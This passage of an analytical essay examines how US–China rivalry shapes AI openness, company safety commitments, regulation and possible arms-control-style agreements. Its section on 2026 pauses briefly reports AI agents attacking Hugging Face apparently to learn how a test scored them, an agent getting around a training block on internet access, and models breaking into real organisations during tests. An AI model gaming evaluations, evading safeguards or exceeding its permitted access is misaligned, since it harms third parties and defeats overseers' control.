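Openness also affects how many countries can compete in AI. A country that couldn't train Kimi K3 can download it, adapt it and run it if it has enough hardware. That doesn't make the country a national actor at the frontier, because it still can't build the next model, but published methods bring it closer to doing so. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started a public project to reproduce R1's training.

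In the simplest version of the 2013 model, safety is inversely proportional to enmity times the number of competitors (*s* = *µ*/(*en*)), so if openness did bring a third competitor into a race between two, enmity would have to fall by a third to keep safety the same. If openness can add competitors, a rise in both openness and the number of capable countries would not show which had caused the other. Closed models can also bring in competitors, if Chinese firms have learned as much from Claude's answers as Anthropic claims.

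### Rivalry between countries or between firms?

Firms in the same country face the same foreign rival and the same government, so differences in their openness must have other causes. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released their best models openly, while Alibaba and ByteDance have kept theirs closed. Based on the releases that followed Alibaba's decision, Transpacifica concluded that the decision reflected company strategy, not government influence. In the United States, Meta and OpenAI have released some models openly, while Anthropic has released none.

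Commercial strategy can explain much of this. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) found that firms open up valuable technology when doing so serves their wider goals, which it calls "strategic market openness". Google's open tools, for example, brought customers to its servers. Meta could use AI to improve its other businesses, whereas OpenAI's business depended on having the leading model.

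A firm's position in the race also seems to affect how open it is. Developers that are behind have less to protect and more need of attention, which may explain why DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta in its Llama years released their models' weights. France's Mistral, which released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, also fits this pattern. ByteDance and Muse Spark are exceptions. If the pattern holds, Chinese firms could become less open as they catch up, even without pressure from their government.

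However, comparing firms can't reveal a pressure that affects all of them equally. American chip controls, for example, might have made every Chinese developer somewhat keener on open releases without removing the differences between Alibaba and DeepSeek. Timing is better evidence of such pressures. Altman changed his tone days after R1, and Chinese officials discussed export limits within months of Mythos. The clearest effects of national rivalry are governments' own actions, such as restricting chips and discouraging travel.

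The rule from satellite imagery and encryption fits fairly well here. American firms, including OpenAI, opened some models when customers could switch to Chinese ones, and closed off others when they thought Chinese firms were learning from them.

| Practice | Direction of change in 2025 and 2026 | Cause claimed | Evidence for that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open weights | Many leading models released, some kept closed | Firms want users, trust and staff | Good, since firms under the same government chose differently |
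| Chinese controls on exporting weights | Registration required, licences proposed | Security and protection of Chinese technology | Fairly good, but no known case of a blocked release |
| American open weights | Some new releases, top models mostly closed | Competition from Chinese open models | Fair for OpenAI, where the timing fits, and weaker for Meta |
| Published research | Slower at Google DeepMind, detailed at DeepSeek | Competition between firms | Fair, but it relies on staff accounts in one newspaper |
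| Researchers' travel | More restricted in China | Official fear of leaks and detention | Fair, from press reports with unnamed sources |
| Access to American models | More restricted for Chinese-owned firms and for hacking | Copying and misuse | Good for copying, while misuse needs no national rival |
| Access to American chips | More restricted | US national security | Strong, since the rule applies to companies based in China |
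| Disclosure of capabilities and tests | Less overall, with large differences between firms | Commercial secrecy | Fair, and weak for national rivalry |
| Outside inspection | Easier for Chinese open models, harder for American models' reasoning | Open weights and defences against copying | Good, since both follow directly from how firms release models |

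## What has the rivalry done to AI safety commitments and rules?

In 2025 and 2026 the leading American AI companies made some of their safety promises depend on what their competitors do, and US officials cited China as a reason not to regulate the companies. The companies don't specify in their policies which country those competitors are in. The closest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so both companies would face much of this pressure even without China. China matters more in Washington, where fear of losing to it has helped keep federal safety rules voluntary.

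### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to doing the latter alone.

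Two conditional promises to delay remain. They cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce in one year as much AI progress as two years would bring at the 2018–2024 rate.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
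- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Whether the first promise applies depends on the nearest competitor, which is probably American. In November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the leading US labs were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The second promise depends on the least careful competitor, so one careless developer in China or the US would release Anthropic from it even if OpenAI and Google had excellent safeguards.

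Competition was not the only reason for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, notes that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the main reason. He told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

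People disagree about how strong the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people responsible for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A critic on LessWrong replied that the policy had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a "massive" change. The old promise was probably weaker than it looked, but breaking it would still have embarrassed Anthropic. The new one leaves "significant lead" undefined, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic has kept it. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix of competitor commitments.

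OpenAI had introduced a similar clause in April 2025, when it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that safety advocates criticized the clause.

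OpenAI published the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, so it may have had Chinese developers in mind. An open-weight model is an obvious candidate to trigger the clause because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. But xAI could also trigger it, and the wording doesn't indicate which developers OpenAI meant.

Anthropic has used China mainly to argue for export controls, and has cited competitors in general to explain why it can't promise to stop. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI.

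### Washington's argument from China

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. President Trump was blunter in September 2026, when he rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*).

Congress has not always accepted the argument. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cited a race with adversaries, but also the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, which companies would object to even without Chinese competition.

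States passed laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Later in the month that Trump issued his order, New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic backed both laws and a bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

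These laws mostly require disclosure, which takes developers little time, so passing them doesn't really show whether a state would slow its own companies while China carried on. They have had some effect on what companies publish. OpenAI has written a separate governance framework that explains how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, and he doubts that the law could stop a company from following the letter of a reporting rule without taking it seriously.

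By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that politics moved far too slowly for AI. The Decoder reported that he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency to have the power to block unsafe models.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord shows that the administration accepted some safety measures even as it talked of a race. The companies agreed to have others check their work, which puts them at less of a disadvantage in a race than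 agreeing to work more slowly would.

### Rules and practice in China

Competition between countries has not stopped the Chinese government from regulating public AI services more closely than the US government does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must first pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI for the first time and calls for stronger risk monitoring. Rules on chatbots that imitate people followed in July.

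Most of these rules concern content. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A developer must test its model on at least 2,000 questions and show that it refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. A model could pass and still help a skilled attacker break into a network. The 2023 rules also exempt systems a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover a powerful model that a lab uses only for its own research. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

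Chinese authorities have started to address the dangers that worry American labs, but mostly without binding rules. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published as guidance in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Competition may have held back stronger rules. The Chinese cabinet's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped it and stressed the healthy development of AI instead. Officials may also have decided that narrower rules were easier to update.

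Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reported in *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) that Chinese output of technical safety research had more than doubled in a year. It also worked with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models and found that none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

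Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test their models and be more open about their safety work. Z.ai had also signed the international commitments made at a summit in Seoul that May. Companies that signed those agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies from both countries in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It collected evidence on 35 indicators, and a panel of independent experts graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI and Meta from the United States and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba from China got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential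 catastrophe.

The index is based on published material and companies' survey answers, so it partly measures how much a company publishes about safety. The institute said this put Chinese companies at a disadvantage in an earlier edition, because they customarily share less information and rely more on government rules than on their own policies. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development. Even so, national rivalry can't explain why Meta and xAI scored much closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic.

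### Pausing without waiting for China

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times in the summer of 2026, although in the simplest race models a developer never slows down unless its rivals do.

From 11 to 13 July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test scored them. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its newest models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training. In its report on the incident, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools until it had better safeguards.

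Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it.

Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted its external hacking evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

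Both companies paused without waiting for each other or a Chinese developer to stop first. The incidents had made the danger concrete and embarrassing, and continuing might have led to lawsuits or regulation. The pauses show that companies can stop briefly despite competition, at least after a public failure. But most lasted weeks and covered only part of the companies' work, so they are much weaker evidence of whether a company would give up its lead.

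### What the companies wrote about China

By then, employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules, although the group's own ambitious plan had put international coordination first.

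Amodei joined the call on 12 September. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

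Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

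*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that the American lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party limited how far the second step could go. Amodei feared that those projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding, or would let China dominate democracies militarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also called for tighter chip controls and stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models.

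Over the year, Anthropic's leaders required less from China as a condition for slowing down. At Davos in January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were open to slowing down a little if Chinese firms agreed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In June, two of Amodei's colleagues, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, proposed a coordinated pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the pause would let labs verify that rivals had slowed, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret". By November, Amodei was asking Congress for a speed limit without waiting for China.

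| Month in 2026 | Proposal | What it required of China |
|---|---|---|
| January | Going a little more slowly | Agreement by Chinese firms |
| June | A coordinated pause | Proof that rivals had slowed |
| September | Pacing in democracies | Nothing, as long as the United States stayed ahead |
| November | A legal speed limit in the United States | Nothing, but chip controls would protect the lead |

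Critics attacked the September essay for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China behind, Chen reported. The newspaper's objection is understandable, since Amodei had asked China to cooperate on safety and had also asked the US government to cut off China's chip supply.

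mtslive, in *America First*, points out a tension in the American debate. If only the United States can produce a frontier model, it may be able to slow down without any agreement. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion in more detail. Limiting American labs' computing power would probably cost them part of their lead but not all of it. Holding finished models back for six months might barely change the gap, because Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This rests on uncertain estimates of how much they learn that way. If the estimates are roughly right, though, China is a weaker reason for American companies to hurry than their leaders often suggest.

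### After October

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of developing its next model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if security had not improved enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than a hundred other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

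Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The timing made this easier, since the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, saying they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

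Other companies responded unevenly. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, UA.News reported. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI, and that the rules would protect firms that can afford many lawyers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar thought Amodei's plan was too weak. They have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic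 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Competition has also weakened outside evaluation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both already accepted. To protect trade secrets, thezvi reports, the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has. An evaluator with that access would be better at catching a broken promise, but also more likely to carry a useful technique to a competitor.

### Does talking about a race create one?

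Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. People who believe they are in a race have less patience for public debate about how to use a technology, and they are quicker to see rivals as enemies. A government that hears its rival talk about winning may also start racing, which would make the talk of a race true. Such talk raises what the 2013 race model calls enmity.

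In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the other. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was making an all-out attempt to build it first. It seemed more interested in spreading AI through the economy. Meanwhile, Americans were using the supposed race to argue against regulation.

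Bauschard also warns that the leader's success could frighten the rival into acting. He cites a 2025 report warning that if China thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before it was too late. He also thinks people who fear a Chinese lead should specify what China would lead in, since a slightly better model is of little military use to a country that can't build drones in large numbers. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for treating Chinese autocracy as a reason to build a technology he himself considers so dangerous.

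One reply is that the competition is real and rhetoric did not create it. Chinese models are months behind American ones, the two governments restrict each other's access to technology, and in 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Bauschard himself says the United States would be reckless to abandon AI and hope that others followed.

But most of this reply doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because two countries can compete hard over chips, customers and military uses without either committing everything to superintelligence. The disagreement is about what the Chinese government is trying to do, and exports and benchmark scores are weak evidence of that. However, his evidence is from before Mythos and the draft export controls of 2026, and China's aims may have changed since then.

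It is harder to show that the talk itself changed anyone's behaviour. Politicians who dislike regulation would look for arguments against it anyway, and China is a convenient one. The Global Times editorial slightly supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Amodei had proposed slowing down, which should have been welcome in Beijing, but because he also wrote about keeping China behind, the newspaper treated the proposal as a move against China.

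### American rivals or Chinese ones?

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, but Amodei is willing to accept one of 60 to 90 days if federal law requires it. Such a law would make OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI wait too. It would not bind Chinese developers, so Anthropic would lose as much ground to them as if it waited that long alone. This suggests that American competitors, rather than Chinese ones, keep the voluntary wait short. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic may also have wanted to try a short wait first, or have asked Congress for more than it expected to get.

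If the nearest American lab is three months behind Anthropic, the six-week delay uses up almost half of Anthropic's lead. Against a Chinese lab that is six to twelve months behind, it uses up between an eighth and a quarter. Anthropic could therefore repeat the delay several times before a Chinese lab overtook it, but perhaps only once before an American one did.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also blames domestic competition. He describes a few companies racing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race when it called for everyone to slow down. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he also thinks competition between firms can improve safety. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those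 companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account. The pressure he describes would hardly work between countries, since few engineers choose between jobs at Anthropic and DeepSeek.

China has influenced what the US government is prepared to require more than what each company does from month to month. It sets the upper limit on pacing in Amodei's plan, and it gives the White House a reason to prefer a voluntary accord to a law. A common rule could stop American companies from hurrying each other, so if fear of China is part of why Washington won't impose one, the national rivalry is also partly responsible for the domestic race.

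## Is agreement easier with one, two or many states?

Two rivals usually find it easier to agree on limits than a larger group does, but a third country that stays outside can undo their agreement. A country with a monopoly can restrain itself without an agreement, but it needs one to stop other countries from developing the same technology. The United States tried to get such an agreement for the atomic bomb in 1946 and failed.

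### Pairs, free riders and small groups

When states share an inspector, the number of pairs that could distrust each other is a poor guide to how difficult agreement is. Five states form ten such pairs, and the roughly 190 members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty form almost 18,000. But Peru doesn't need to check on Norway, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects both.

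Free-riding is a more serious problem. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups provide too little of anything that benefits all their members, because each member bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a country that slows its AI development loses 10 units and prevents 30 units of harm, which would have fallen equally on every country in the group. In a group of two, the country spares itself 15 units of harm, so it will slow down even if the other doesn't. In a group of five, it spares itself only 6, so it would rather leave slowing down to the others.

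Some scholars concluded that cooperation between states needs one dominant state to bear the burden. Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, replied in 1985 that a few large states could share it. In the example, if any two of the five countries slow down, each gains 12 and gives up 10, so both benefit from a deal even if the other three contribute nothing. With ten countries, at least four must slow down for the deal to benefit them.

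The United States and China could be such a group for AI, since they have nearly all the leading developers. But a free rider in that example only fails to contribute, whereas a country that keeps racing to develop AI also catches up. A deal between the two leaders would therefore be safe only while everyone else stayed well behind.

Kenneth Oye, also writing in 1985, gave two other reasons why cooperation is harder in larger groups: it is harder to see who has cheated, and harder to punish only the cheat. If two countries promise to develop AI slowly and one breaks the promise, the other can respond by speeding up. Among five countries, the same response would also punish the three others that kept their promise. Oye suggested breaking large negotiations into smaller ones, or creating institutions to monitor all the participants.

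### Inspection can reveal too much

Even two states may fail to agree if inspections would endanger the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must show that a state is keeping its promise without revealing so much that a rival could use the information against it, and that sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

Suppose each visit by inspectors has a 15% chance of catching a violation, and the other side wants at least an 80% chance overall. That takes ten visits. If each visit also has a 2% chance of exposing an important secret, ten visits have an 18% chance of exposing one. A state willing to accept a risk of at most 10% would refuse. If better methods reduce the risk of exposure to 1% a visit, the total falls just below 10% and the two sides can agree.

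One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s and accused them of spying. American officials later acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range missiles. That agreement relied on satellites, which could count launch silos without anyone going inside. Satellites can also find a large data centre and help to estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who examined the computers could find out, but might also learn how the company trains its models. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress can destroy a pacing agreement. Inspection is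 the obvious way to prevent this, but it requires the kind of access governments least want to give.

### The American offer of 1946

In early 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, planned how the world might control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, rejected a ban on atomic weapons backed only by inspectors. The same plants could make reactor fuel or material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended to do with them.

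The Acheson–Lilienthal report instead proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Nobody else would be allowed to run such a plant for any purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn the others, which would still have plants on theirs.

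Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators must face certain punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. Under his plan, states would first sign the treaty and put the controls into operation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. It would hand over its knowledge in stages along the way.

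Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out controls separately.

Each order would have left one side exposed if the process stopped halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union could have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. The United States could have destroyed its bombs under Gromyko's, with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

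Soviet leaders had other objections. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection there. The Soviets also depended on secrecy for their defence, since American bombers couldn't easily hit factories they couldn't locate. This is Coe and Vaynman's problem in an extreme form, because the authority would have searched the whole country for uranium. Better terms might not have helped, though. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

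The failure is only one case, but its cause seems general. A monopolist that offers to give up its lead must either wait until its rivals have stopped, which requires them to accept staying behind in the meantime, or trust them to stop before it can check that they have. Two states with similar weapons can make equal concessions at the same time.

### A test ban in eleven days

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, its leaders cited the French tests and the Berlin crisis. They may have wanted to test anyway, but the French tests gave them a respectable excuse.

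Talks on a permanent ban then stalled over inspection. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought that even two or three would help Western spies.

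That July, negotiators from the three governments met in Moscow and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each country could detect from outside. They left out underground tests, the hardest part of the problem. They agreed on the text in eleven days, after a committee of eighteen countries in Geneva had been discussing disarmament for over a year. The small number of negotiators helped, but so did the Cuban missile crisis, public alarm about radioactive fallout and the decision to allow underground tests.

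The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race, since both superpowers went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. Over a hundred other countries signed, but France and China, the two most likely to ignore it, refused. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964 and continued atmospheric testing until 1980.

### A treaty for everyone else

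The superpowers found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than on limits for themselves. Neither wanted West Germany to have its own bomb, and both feared that a world with many nuclear states would drag them into a war. In August 1967 they put identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty before the Geneva committee, with the article on inspection left blank because they hadn't settled it. In earlier work, Coe and Vaynman described the result as collusion between the superpowers.

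The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, all members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty commits them to pursue nuclear disarmament "in good faith".

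Countries without nuclear weapons pressed for the promises on technology and disarmament. Some, such as Italy, didn't want to be bound permanently, so the treaty's first term was 25 years. Two governments could draft the treaty alone, but they needed other countries to accept it, which gave those countries some influence over its terms.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager note in *The IAEA Solution* that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain this, because many of the 40 rely on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and inspectors missed much of it because they mostly visited the sites Iraq had declared.

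### When suppliers compete

A country that can't build a technology alone may still be able to buy it. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that the number of nuclear suppliers matters because, if one supplier insists on strict inspection, a buyer can threaten to go to another. The spread of nuclear technology then depends on whether the great powers can keep the suppliers united.

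Gheorghe thinks great powers control nuclear sales best when one of them dominates the world and worst when there are several. With two, control falls somewhere in between and depends on how intense their rivalry is, since a bitter rival may sell to a questionable buyer to win an ally. This refines the earlier explanation of Atoms for Peace, in which competition for allies loosened control over reactor science.

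In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London to agree on common conditions for sales. Around the same time West Germany was selling Brazil a complete set of nuclear plants, and France had agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that could extract plutonium. American pressure led South Korea to drop its purchase in 1976, and France stopped supplying Pakistan two years later. Pakistan still got the bomb, using centrifuge designs an engineer had taken from the Netherlands.

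Gheorghe's argument carries over fairly well to advanced AI chips, because that market has few suppliers. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, Trump said that he wanted China to get only older chips, but that if America didn't sell them, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Tight control can therefore create a new supplier, which may later sell to others. The argument fits open-weight models less well, because a buyer has nothing to bargain over once the developer has given the model to everyone, and the developer can't add conditions afterwards.

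### When restraint pays

Stafford and Trager base a race model on the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader shares some of its knowledge, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Both save effort because they no longer duplicate each other's discoveries, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work. If the leader pays every year, it will stop paying once its lead is so large that the laggard can't catch up. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays the full amount upfront, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

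Whether a leader and a laggard can strike a bargain depends on the gap between them. When small advances along the way aren't worth much, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large. American chip controls are meant to widen the gap, which works against a bargain that requires the laggard to be close. The leader would also have to find knowledge to share that helps the laggard without bringing it much closer to the dangerous technology. That was hard with nuclear reactors, and some scholars think civilian nuclear aid helped weapons spread.

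Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically useful mental work. They sort the possibilities into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states fear disaster enough to pause whatever the other does.
- In Trust, each will pause if the other does, but races if the other races.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
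- In Preemption, both race.

A simplified calculation shows when two evenly matched states would keep an agreement to pause. Each state values winning at 1, losing safely at 0 and a disaster at −*C*. If both pause, there is no risk of disaster and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one state races while the other pauses, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 15% chance of happening (Roussel and colleagues' figure). Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The pause holds if *C* is above about 2.3, meaning that each state considers a disaster more than twice as bad as winning is good.

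But suppose the other state is already racing. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, the risk is 15% whether or not the second state joins in, and joining gives it a chance to win, so it races however large *C* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses this reasoning, in which the shared harm cancels out. A treaty can hold under this assumption, but neither state will pause first. If each racing state instead adds its own 15% risk, joining makes disaster more likely, and a state that puts *C* above 2.8 will pause alone, even without a treaty.

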